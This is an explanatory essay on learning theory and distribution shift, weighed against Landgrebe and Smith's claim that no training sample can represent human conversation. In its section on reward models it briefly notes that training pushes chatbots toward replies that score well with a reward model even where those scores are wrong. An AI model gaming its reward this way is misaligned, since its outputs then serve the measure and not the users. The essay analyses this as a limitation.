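# Learned Predictors, Complex Systems and Unrepresentative Training Data

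## What it means for training data to represent a task

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A learned predictor is a model whose parameters are fitted to examples of inputs and outputs so that it can produce outputs for new inputs. One example is a spam filter trained on old messages that people have labeled as spam or not spam. Another is a weather model trained to predict tomorrow's atmosphere from today's. A chatbot is also a learned predictor, since its underlying language model takes the conversation so far as input and produces a continuation.

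Statistical theory explains why learned predictors work on new inputs, but only when those inputs resemble the training examples in a precise sense. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that some systems, including human conversation, can never supply suitable examples. They conclude that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that matches the general intelligence of humans, is impossible. Whether this follows depends on what it takes for a set of examples to represent a task.

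### Measured error and expected error

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who wants to predict from homework grades which students will pass the final exam. The data are last year's homework grades, which are the inputs, and exam results, which are the outputs. A simple rule would predict a pass for everyone above some threshold grade. The rule's measured error is the number of wrong predictions it makes on n past students, divided by n. The teacher cares about the expected error, which is the probability that the rule will be wrong about a student whose result nobody knows yet.

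That probability depends on where the students come from. The training distribution gives the probabilities of inputs and outputs in the process that produced the examples. The deployment distribution gives those probabilities in the setting where people use the model. If the two distributions are identical and the examples are independent, each past student is like a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the expected error, so the average error over many past students approaches the expected error.

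A rule's error must be measured on examples that were not used to train it. A rule that copies the answer of the most similar past student has a measured error of zero on those past students, because each student is most similar to themselves. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples, train on the rest, and measure error on the held-back examples.

Error measured on fresh examples is a good estimate of expected error, and Seldin gives a bound on the chance that it is too low. If someone chooses among M candidate rules by their results on n examples, the chance that any rule's expected error exceeds its measured error by ε or more is at most M × e^(−2nε²). For a single rule, 10,000 held-back examples and a gap of two percentage points, the bound is about 1 in 3,000. For the best of 1,000 rules compared on the same examples, it is about 1 in 3, so a test set becomes less reliable with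 repeated use. More examples lower the bound quickly, but it assumes that all cases come from a single distribution. If new cases come from a different one, Seldin notes, the measured error no longer estimates the error on those cases, and a larger sample from the old distribution does not fix this.

### Three ways for the match to fail

A hypothetical spam filter misclassifies 1% of commercial mail (type A) and 20% of mail that looks like personal correspondence (type B). In the training data, 90% of messages are type A and 10% are type B, so the overall error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

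If a user receives the two types in equal numbers, the filter's error becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Only the mix of messages has changed, not the filter or the correct verdict on any message. Any difference between the training and deployment distributions is called distribution shift, and this kind is the mildest because both error rates could already be measured from the training data. Anyone who knows the new mix can calculate the 10.5% in advance and retrain the filter with more weight on type B.

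Suppose instead that a tenth of the new user's mail is of type C, which never occurred in training, such as messages whose text is inside an image. With 80% type A and 10% type B, the familiar mail contributes 2.8 percentage points of error. Type C contributes between 0 and 10 points, so the total is between 2.8% and 12.8%, and the training data cannot narrow that range. Giving type C extra weight does not help, because there are no type C examples to weight. The training data lack coverage, the extent to which situations met in use also occur in the training data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state formally that outside the region where the training distribution has any probability, the relation between input and output is mathematically arbitrary, so no quantity that depends on it there can be estimated from training data. The coverage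 condition has different names across statistics. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists "positivity" in the study of cause and effect and "support overlap" in importance sampling, a method of reweighting samples.

In the remaining case, the relation between input and output changes. The mail looks exactly as it did in training, but some of it should now be classified differently. Suppose offers from one retailer make up 5% of all messages and belong to type A. Earlier users regarded them as spam, but the new user wants them. The filter's accuracy on those messages falls from 99% to 1%, and its overall error rises from 2.9% to 7.8%. Checking the inputs will not reveal the problem, because they look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that a news classifier has the same problem when it moves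 between cities, because the same article is local news for one paper and world news for another.

The technical literature calls a change in the relation "concept shift" and usually groups a changed mix and missing coverage together as "covariate shift". This grouping hides the difference that matters most in practice, which is that reweighting can correct a changed mix but not missing coverage. Whether a shift counts as a change in the relation also depends on which variables the predictor receives. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of such changes in tabular data, such as income records, to missing variables. If the filter's input included the user's past orders, the retailer's offers to customers and to strangers would be different inputs, and the apparent change in the relation would become a change in the mix or a gap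 in coverage.

### A bound on error in a new domain

How much can anyone guarantee about a model that leaves its training distribution? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a model h, chosen from some class of possible models, that gives yes-or-no answers. For every h in the class,

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½d + λ.

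The error in the old domain is the familiar quantity that held-back examples estimate.

The distance d concerns inputs only. Take any two models in the class and ask how often they disagree with each other in the old domain, and how often in the new one. Half of d is the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair of models can produce. The definition looks roundabout, but it ignores differences between the domains that could not matter to models of this class, and it leads to a practical test. One trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, the domains are close; if it separates them easily, they are far apart. The test needs no correct answers from the new domain, only a pile of inputs. (Working from a finite pile adds a further term to the bound, which shrinks as the pile grows.)

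The quantity λ is the smallest combined error, old domain plus new, that any single model in the class achieves, and h* is the model that achieves it. The proof bounds the error of h in the new domain by comparing h with h*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate in the old domain by at most ½d. In the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound, in which λ is the sum of the two errors of h*.

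If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both domains, and training on the old domain alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the new one. The retailer's offers are an example. The inputs are identical in the two domains, so d is zero. But any model must be wrong about each offer in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 5%, which allows the error to rise from 2.9% to 7.8%.

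λ is also the term that nobody can estimate without labels (correct outputs) from the new domain. It includes the error of h* there, which can only be measured against those labels. Unlabelled inputs are not enough, because they can look the same whether or not the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled data from the new domain to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old model.

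They tested the theory on Amazon reviews, training classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Clothing reviews were the new domain, and reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware were the old ones. They judged λ small enough to ignore, reasoning that words of praise are the same whatever the product. Greater distance between domains went with greater error. But the bound was useless as a numerical guarantee in some cases. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error of a coin toss. Because the bound is an upper limit on error, a high value means that the theory cannot guarantee a model will do well, not that the model will fail. People who argue that there are things machines can never learn sometimes infer the second from the first.

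### Every generalisation assumes some structure

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming a fixed relation between input and output is not enough to get rid of λ. Even with a fixed relation, an algorithm without labels from the new domain has no guarantee of success unless the inputs are similar in the two domains and some model in the class does well in both. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look the same from the available data, where reweighting the examples helps greatly in one task and does severe damage in the other.

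Training examples alone do not determine the output for a new input. Suppose the examples pair the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The obvious rule is to double the input, which gives 20 for an input of 10. But the rule 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits the three examples perfectly for every value of c, and for an input of 10 it gives 20 + 504c, which can be any number. A preference for straight lines would favour c = 0, but that preference comes from outside the data.

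All learned predictors have preferences like this one. The rule that copies the most similar past student assumes that similar grades lead to similar results. Chen and Xia show that the relation is arbitrary outside the training data, then derive an error bound that holds there by assuming smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input may change the model's output only by a limited amount. Their method pairs each new input with old ones nearby and compares the correct outputs across the pairs, so it still needs labelled data from both domains. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) makes the general point that, with no assumption about how the two distributions are related, the task "is clearly impossible".

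Saying that a situation is absent from the training data is incomplete without specifying which differences between situations matter for the output. Almost every email is new when compared letter by letter, but email filters still work because words and phrases recur and the classification depends mostly on those. A claim that a task lies beyond all possible training data must therefore show not only that the new cases differ from the old ones, but also that no available assumption about structure would let a predictor generalize from the old cases to the new.

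### When each output changes the next input

A chatbot's reply largely determines what the user writes next, and a car's steering determines what its camera sees a second later, whereas a spam filter's decision on one message has little effect on the next message to arrive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observe in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that when a model influences its later inputs, as in the first two cases, the usual assumption of independent examples from one distribution fails, and performance has to be judged on the observations that the model's own behaviour brings about.

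Write x₁, x₂ and so on for what the model receives at each turn and a₁, a₂ and so on for what it does. The probability of a whole history is then a product:

P(x₁) × π(a₁ | x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | x₁, a₁, x₂) × …

The factors marked P describe how the world behaves, such as how a user replies or how the road curves. The factors marked π are the model's probabilities for each action, given everything that has happened so far. Changing the model changes π, and therefore the probabilities of whole histories, even if P stays the same. Records of people talking or driving come from the people's π, but a model trained on them acts with its own. Any difference between the two, even a single early mistake, can lead the model into histories that are rare in the records.

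The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the length of an exchange. If an exchange can continue in 20 ways at each turn, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible histories after five turns and more than 10 trillion after ten. A million recorded five-turn exchanges, all different, would contain less than a third of the possible five-turn histories.

These numbers are much smaller if most of the history is irrelevant. A chess player, for example, can choose a move from the current position and hardly needs the list of earlier moves. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The theory usually assumes that what happens next depends only on the current observation and action, and that this dependence is the same at all times. Under these assumptions, according to *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some policy that uses only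 the current observation does at least as well as any policy that uses the full history. With 20 possible observations, there would then be 20 situations to cover instead of 3.2 million. Whether this reduction is possible depends on the task.

A model can change its surroundings on a larger scale too. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this by making the distribution a function D(θ) of the parameters θ of the model in use, so the relevant error is that of model θ on D(θ). Retraining on fresh data produces a new model, which shifts the distribution again when deployed, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that this cycle can leave a suboptimal model in service throughout. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that repeated retraining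 converges if the loss function is well behaved and the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. The final model is the best one for the data it causes, though another model might have had a lower error on the data it would have caused.

### Complex, stationary and ergodic processes

In this debate, a complex system has many interacting parts, and its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings and may change in kind over time. Landgrebe and Smith stress that complex systems differ from complicated ones. A mechanical watch is complicated, but its parts can do only what the watchmaker designed them to do. An economy acquires new products, firms and laws, so even the set of states it could be in changes.

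A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date, so that any given sequence of outcomes is as likely next year as this year. Throws of a die are stationary, but spam is not, because spammers alter their messages to get past the filters. When a process is not stationary, the training distribution may differ from the later deployment distribution in any of the ways described above.

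A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) uses the usual example of gas in a chamber, where following one molecule's velocity for a long time gives the same average as measuring all the molecules at one moment. A process can be stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, without being ergodic. For example, somebody might pick at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then toss the chosen coin forever. The average share of heads across all possible runs is 50%, but the share in any single run settles at either 90% or 10%. A person would soon learn about both coins by watching many separate runs, but would learn nothing about the other coin by watching only one, however long it was.

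*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) analyses the best-known example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble in which a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails each round. The expected factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a typical long run has about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round. After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150 and a median wealth of 52 cents. A few very lucky runs raise the average, while almost everyone goes broke. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) concludes that the expected value is misleading for an individual gambler. This arithmetic does not depend on the broader claims that Peters bases on such cases, which economists reject, as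 the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reported.

The gamble is nonetheless easy for a learned predictor. Although wealth is not ergodic, the coin flips are, because each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 independently of the other rounds and with the same probabilities. Peters and Gell-Mann show that the average growth rate of the logarithm of wealth converges to its expected value over a long run. A few thousand observed rounds are enough to learn the two factors and their probabilities, which can then be used to calculate the range of possible fortunes after any number of rounds, including fortunes far outside the record. Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument rests on non-ergodicity, accept that the gamble has this underlying regularity but deny that real complex systems do.

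## Human conversation: the argument that no sample can represent it

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about conversation starts from four conditions that a learned predictor's training data must meet, which they set out in *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019). There must be enough pairs of inputs and outputs, computers must be able to receive them in digital form, similar inputs should lead to similar outputs, and the examples must be numerous enough to include most of the variation that the model will meet in use. Spam filtering meets these conditions because people sort their mail often and have good reason to sort it consistently. Predicting the price of oil does not, because political and economic events have no consistent relation to the price. The environment must also stay stable. If new inputs stop matching the training distribution, Landgrebe and Smith wrote, "the model will fail",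 and nothing will alert the user.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) applied this reasoning to dialogue in a second paper that year, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, and that because computers can only run mathematical models, no computer can reproduce that behaviour. A machine with general intelligence would have to reproduce it, because people express their intelligence mainly through language and almost any use of such a machine would involve understanding what people say or write. They concluded that there can be no such machine.

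They count a machine as successful only if it can hold a spoken conversation of any length, see the other person, respond to gestures and facial expressions, and take the initiative as well as answer. The person must also not have to make any special effort to accommodate the machine.

### Three obstacles to a model of dialogue

One obstacle is the assumptions that mathematical models make. Differential equations work for a few variables with known relations, but a dialogue depends on far too many variables. Stochastic process models, which describe random change over time, need other simplifications. Brownian motion, for example, assumes that each change is independent of the past and follows a bell curve. Many other models assume the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation in which Mary's seventh remark requires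 Jack to recall her third. This reminds Jack of an experience Mary doesn't know about. He answers with that experience in mind, so his reply makes sense to him but surprises her.

The example shows that dialogue lacks the Markov property if the present state is only the latest remark. But any process has the property if the present state includes the whole history, and a language model receives the conversation so far, up to some maximum length. Because whole histories hardly ever repeat, the difficulty then becomes the amount of data.

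Landgrebe and Smith also call each utterance "erratic" and compare it to the decay of a radioactive atom, which nothing beforehand determines. The comparison counts against their argument, because although nobody can tell when a particular atom will decay, the share of a large sample that decays in an hour is highly predictable. Their paper itself lists radioactive decay among the things that differential equations describe well.

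Their second obstacle is variety. What people say depends on their biography, habits, abilities and intentions, and its meaning changes with tone, posture and setting. Even a pause may mean that the conversation is over, that the other person should speak, or that a battle of wills has begun. Every combination of these features is a rare event, so no collection of recordings could include enough of them. Interviews are too stylised to help, and recordings from assistants such as Siri and Alexa show only people talking to machines. In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith put the point more strongly, writing that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material" (quoted in Rapaport, 2023, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*).

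Variety is only a problem for a predictor if it changes the correct output and follows no pattern that the examples reveal. In one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples, a salmon catches a smelt "because it was quick", and an otter then catches the salmon "because it was slow". A machine needs some knowledge of who hunts whom to work out that "it" means the salmon both times. The pair of sentences may be new, but a great many other sentences reflect the same facts, that quick hunters succeed and slow prey get caught.

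The remaining obstacle is that nobody records how people interpret what they hear. Jack's reply depends on how he interprets Mary's remark, and that interpretation exists only in his head. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that training data can never cover the dependence between successive utterances, because an essential link, the listener's interpretation, is always missing.

This conclusion is too strong. Write h for the conversation so far, i for a possible interpretation of it, and u for the next utterance. Then

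P(u | h) = Σ P(i | h) × P(u | i, h),

where the sum runs over all possible interpretations. Transcripts contain h and u but never i, and that is enough to estimate the left-hand side, which is what a model learns when it trains on continuing conversations. Suppose that 30% of people decline an invitation to the lake because of memories they keep to themselves. A model can learn the 30% from transcripts without any record of the memories. It cannot tell whether this particular Jack will decline, but neither can Mary. The gap in the record does real damage when the same words call for different replies depending on what the speaker meant, and nothing in the transcript shows which meaning was intended. The interpretation is then a missing variable, like the past orders that the spam filter could not see.

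Landgrebe and Smith make an exception for stereotyped dialogues, such as booking a hotel room or arranging a haircut by telephone, for which there might eventually be enough data. They note that customers who want a quick answer will speak clearly and keep to expected phrases, and they forecast that such systems would satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests in the medium term. But hotel guests also have biographies, moods and private memories, and their calls lack the Markov property too. A sample of calls can be good enough only if most of this variation makes no difference to the booking. The three obstacles are therefore matters of degree, and the case against open conversation depends on showing that the variation matters there in ways no sample could reveal.

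### Seven marks of a complex system

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, second edition, 2025) gives the argument a wider basis in physics. It keeps the first edition's core claim that machines equal to human intelligence are mathematically impossible, mainly because human intelligence belongs to a complex system and mathematics cannot model such systems well enough.

In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) explains the book's seven marks of a complex system. Such a system evolves, gaining and losing parts and even kinds of part. Its parts interact in ways that depend on what each of them is, unlike Newtonian bodies, for which mass and velocity are enough. It typically involves all four basic physical forces at once. It is non-ergodic, so averaging over its possible states does not predict its path. It is driven, meaning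 a reliable source of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. It depends on context, because the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting. Finally, it is chaotic, so small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Simon calls a system "fully complex" if it has all seven marks, but in 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a single one is enough to make a system complex. That makes the class of complex systems very large, and it would include Peters and Gell-Mann's coin-flip gamble, which is non-ergodic in wealth but easy to learn. Having one of the marks therefore does not show that learned predictors cannot model a system.

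Simon finds two arguments that complex systems make general intelligence in machines impossible. The first is that people cope with complex systems around them, such as weather and markets, and a machine could do the same only with adequate models of those systems. The second is that the brain is itself a complex system, and engineers could build general intelligence only by emulating it. Language is part of both arguments. According to Rapaport, the book treats mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

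In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith accept that a machine can partially emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Their 2026 paper describes language models as partial models too, and gives mostly correct syntax as an example of what these models capture.

### From a missing guarantee to an impossibility

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restated the argument in terms of statistical learning theory. With D₀ for the training distribution and D₁ for the deployment distribution, they describe a mismatch between the two as

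D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀.

When this holds, they write, even excellent results in training and testing provide "no guarantee as to future performance". They believe it always holds for human intelligence, because people and their environment are complex and non-ergodic, and conclude that adequate sampling is impossible.

Taken literally, the formula has no clear meaning, because ∪ joins two sets and a distribution is an assignment of probabilities, not a set. The sentence that introduces the formula means only that the two distributions differ, which is true of almost every learned predictor in use, including spam filters that work well.

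A more charitable reading takes D₀ and D₁ as the sets of input-output pairs that can occur in training and in use, respectively. Their union is then larger than D₀ exactly when some pairs can occur in use but not in training. In such a pair, either the input is new, which is missing coverage, or a familiar input has an output it never had in training, which is a change in the relation. This reading also fits a later passage, where Landgrebe and Smith explain high benchmark scores by the size of the intersection between training and deployment data.

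Read this way, the formula describes a real danger but not its size, since one new pair among billions satisfies it as fully as a complete mismatch does. As with the spam filter's unfamiliar mail, missing coverage leaves the size of the added error unknown. Nor does "no guarantee" imply "impossible", just as a high value of Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not show that a classifier will do badly. The 2019 statement that a model "will fail" outside its training distribution would support the conclusion, but learning theory supports only the weaker statement of 2026.

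A sample can also cover every case that a non-ergodic process produces. Suppose callers to a helpline ask either about opening hours or about refunds, in alternating runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 calls and so on. The cumulative share of calls about opening hours never settles, but keeps moving between roughly one third and two thirds. The process is therefore non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, which includes any process whose average over time has no limit. But the first two calls cover both questions, so a system that stores them needs no more examples as long as the correct answers stay the same.

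### Learning without a fixed distribution

The helpline is a simple case of a general result. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked which random processes produce inputs that allow learning, without assuming that the inputs are independent, stationary or ergodic. A fixed but unknown rule determines the correct output for each input. A learner sees n inputs with their correct outputs, then predicts the outputs for all later inputs. Learning is "universal" if the long-run average error goes to zero as n grows, whatever the rule is.

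Hanneke proved that universal learning is possible exactly when the process meets a condition that amounts to coverage. However the possible inputs are divided into a sequence of separate cells, the long-run share of inputs that fall in cells containing none of the first n inputs must go to zero as n grows. All stationary processes meet this condition, whether or not they are ergodic, and so do many processes whose frequencies never converge, including the helpline.

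Continuing to learn during use also helps. Hanneke constructed a method that keeps learning from new inputs without seeing their correct outputs, and proved that it succeeds on every process that allows universal learning of this kind. No method that stops learning after training can do this when the possible inputs form a continuum.

Some learners, such as forecasters, find out the correct output after each prediction. Hanneke showed that more processes are learnable in this setting but left open exactly which ones. Blanchard (2022) proved in *Universal Online Learning* that they are exactly those for which, however the inputs are divided into cells, the number of different cells visited grows more slowly than the number of inputs. New kinds of input may keep appearing forever, as long as they become rare. A process that has visited 100 cells after 10,000 inputs and 1,000 cells after a million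 fits this pattern, because the overall rate of new cells has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

Blanchard also found a single method that works whenever any method does. It copies the output of the most similar earlier input, as with the homework grades, but deletes each example after using it twice. Without the deletions, a few misleading examples can supply the wrong answer repeatedly.

These guarantees assume a limit on how bad any one mistake can be. Blanchard notes that without such a limit, universal learning is possible only for processes that visit a finite number of different inputs. This restriction supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument for conversations where one bad reply could be disastrous. Their book gives the example of a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

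The theorems also assume that the correct output for a given input never changes. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2022) drops this assumption, letting an adversary choose the outputs, and still proves guarantees for a much larger class of processes than the stationary ones. But it guarantees only that the learner does at least as well in the long run as any fixed rule, and every fixed rule may do badly if the relation between inputs and outputs keeps changing.

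Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) deal directly with non-ergodicity in stationary processes in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*. They start from the known theorem that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, so its entire history can be treated as the output of one ergodic process picked at random. The random choice between two biased coins, described earlier, is such a mixture. A learner who watches one run does not need to know about the other coin, because the future of that run depends only on the coin already in use. Shalizi and Kontorovich proved that if a given number of examples is enough to learn each component, the same number is enough for the mixture.

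Their result applies only if the model predicts later parts of the same run it was trained on. A model trained on one person's conversations and used with somebody else is like a learner who has studied one coin and must predict the other. Chatbot developers reduce this problem by collecting text from very many people, which amounts to sampling many separate runs.

Together, these results show that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. But Landgrebe and Smith could use them to make a stronger argument than their own. If each possible conversation history is its own cell and no history ever repeats, every input falls in a new cell. Both Hanneke's condition and Blanchard's then fail, so universal learning of conversation is impossible.

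This impossibility depends on the learner being universal, meaning that it must cope with every conceivable rule, including rules that assign an unrelated reply to each string of words, so that adding a comma could reverse the right answer. Human languages do not work like that. To rule out learned predictors, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that suitable replies depend on a conversation's history so irregularly that no workable assumption about structure would help. They give reasons to expect great irregularity but do not prove that it is this extreme.

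Hanneke proved that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process allows universal learning, even with unlimited data. Anyone who relies on universal learning is therefore assuming that the process allows it. Landgrebe and Smith also make an assumption when they write that their condition will always hold.

### Imperfect models and new members of a type

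The book requires models of complex systems, such as conversation, to be "adequate". Simon takes this to mean accurate enough for the task at hand, while Rapaport, a computer scientist at the university where Smith teaches, thinks that in practice it means perfect. Rapaport objects that people are not perfect either. They miss puns, and they may respond badly to an emergency under pressure. A self-driving car needs only to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Rapaport adds that every model leaves something out, and that an agent that tried to take everything into account would be unable to act.

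Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that their argument does not depend on perfection. In their view, mathematics can describe only regularities, while intelligence is evident in situations without precedent. Their example was a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. They said nobody knows how to reproduce this ability, even approximately. However, a situation can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar parts that behave in familiar ways, and the parrot's success suggests that such regularities exist for it to use.

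Rapaport's other main objection is that nobody has proved the impossibility. The book states that language does not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open whether an unknown type could work. Rapaport contrasts this with the halting problem, the task of deciding for any given program whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that no program, including those not yet written, can do this in every case. The book instead relies partly on the judgment of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen. Rapaport answers that our distant ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

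In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith appealed to results in thermodynamics and to limits on human mathematical ability, which they consider almost certainly biological. These could be good reasons for pessimism, but they don't prove that people will never invent the mathematics required. The 2026 paper also ends with a statement of belief that the human mind cannot create it, even with the help of optimisation algorithms.

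Simon challenges the claim that people cope with complex systems in a way that machines cannot. Nobody copes with a hurricane by having an exact model of it, and the best tools people have are imperfect computer models. Either such models are enough, in which case a machine can cope by using them, or people do not cope either. In 2024, Landgrebe and Smith responded to a version of this objection in another essay by Simon. They agreed that the argument as Simon reconstructed it was flawed, but said that it was not their argument and that the flaw would disappear if one stopped thinking of the brain as a kind of computer.

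Simon also distinguishes copying an individual from producing a new member of a type. Predicting when and where a particular hurricane will reach land is very difficult, but simulating realistic hurricanes is easier because the simulation does not have to match any actual storm. Similarly, a machine with human-level intelligence would not have to duplicate anyone's brain. This distinction also resolves much of the worry about Jack's private memories. A model would need those memories to predict Jack's next remark, but to take part in a conversation, it only needs to produce a remark that a sensible participant might make.

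Landgrebe and Smith write in their 2026 paper that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But each human life is also a single trajectory, and people hold conversations without a predictive model of everything around them. An exact simulation of a person, if one were possible, would not need to forecast the world to talk as that person does. Landgrebe and Smith's better argument is that nobody could obtain the equations and initial conditions for such a simulation, which they estimate would involve roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This argument rules out building a conversational machine by exact simulation, but it does not rule out building one that learns from what people say.

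### Two claims from 2019

In their dialogue paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that reinforcement learning could not produce convincing conversation. In Go, a program can play millions of games and score each one automatically. A conversation has no winner and, they argued, nothing else that a machine could score generally and consistently. They criticised the substitutes that researchers had tried. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce used the number of turns per session, which rewards long conversations whether or not they are good. Another group gave points for avoiding dull phrases and repetition, with results that Landgrebe and Smith called "appalling". They also rejected learning the score from observed behaviour, arguing that too few patterns in dialogue recur often enough for this to work.

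Developers have since solved the practical problem by asking people to compare replies. They then fit a reward model, a learned predictor that gives each reply a score r. In a common version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores two points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Once fitted, it can score any number of new replies automatically. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

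So the claim that reinforcement learning could not apply to dialogue was wrong, although part of the reasoning behind it still holds. People have compared only a sample of possible replies, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, including replies unlike any in the sample, whose scores may be wrong. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith criticised leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' preferences, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same criticism applies to reward models.

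Landgrebe and Smith's other claim was that users would immediately recognise XiaoIce and similar chatbots of the day by their bland answers or their growing incoherence as a conversation went on. Six years later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold two simultaneous five-minute text conversations, one with a person and one with a program, and then decide which partner was human. When the researchers instructed the best-performing model to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person.

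This does not show that Landgrebe and Smith were wrong about the programs of 2019. But they also gave a reason meant to apply to machines in general. They wrote that most people would notice that a machine has no intentions, because it cannot react properly as a conversation develops. People often fail to notice, at least in short written exchanges. The test falls well short of Landgrebe and Smith's own standard, which requires speech, vision and conversations of any length, and they had already rejected Turing's original version as a criterion. A five-minute conversation also leaves little time for the errors that build up when a request unfolds over several turns.

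### Sequences absent from the training data

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction that is easier to test. They expect well-designed evaluations to show that models cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, while even very large training sets contain only around 10¹³ tokens. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but almost any new paragraph that a user writes contains sequences that were never in the training data, and chatbots routinely answer such paragraphs sensibly.

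The prediction is more plausible if it means that models cannot solve problems whose solutions they have not seen. Landgrebe and Smith support it with evidence that test questions leak into training data. They report that OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models initially scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a test designed to limit such leaks, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that harder tasks explain some of this gap, and that their thesis does not follow from flaws in benchmarks.

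A proof that nobody has found cannot leak into a model's training data. The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. According to Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, the proof checker Lean has certified the proof, and human experts have read and understood it.

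The training data may well have contained many of the techniques and definitions in the proof, but they could not have contained the proof itself. The system combined existing knowledge into something new and correct, so the prediction is false for mathematics even on the more plausible reading. The result also illustrates why shared structure between new and old cases matters, since the new theorem followed the same rules of logic as every earlier theorem in the training data.

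Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this is why mathematics proves little about conversation. A valid proof stays valid whatever the reader's mood or culture, and a program can check every step. In their 2019 paper, they already accepted that machines can outperform people where automatic scoring is possible, as it is in Go and for proofs in a formal language. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), but they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

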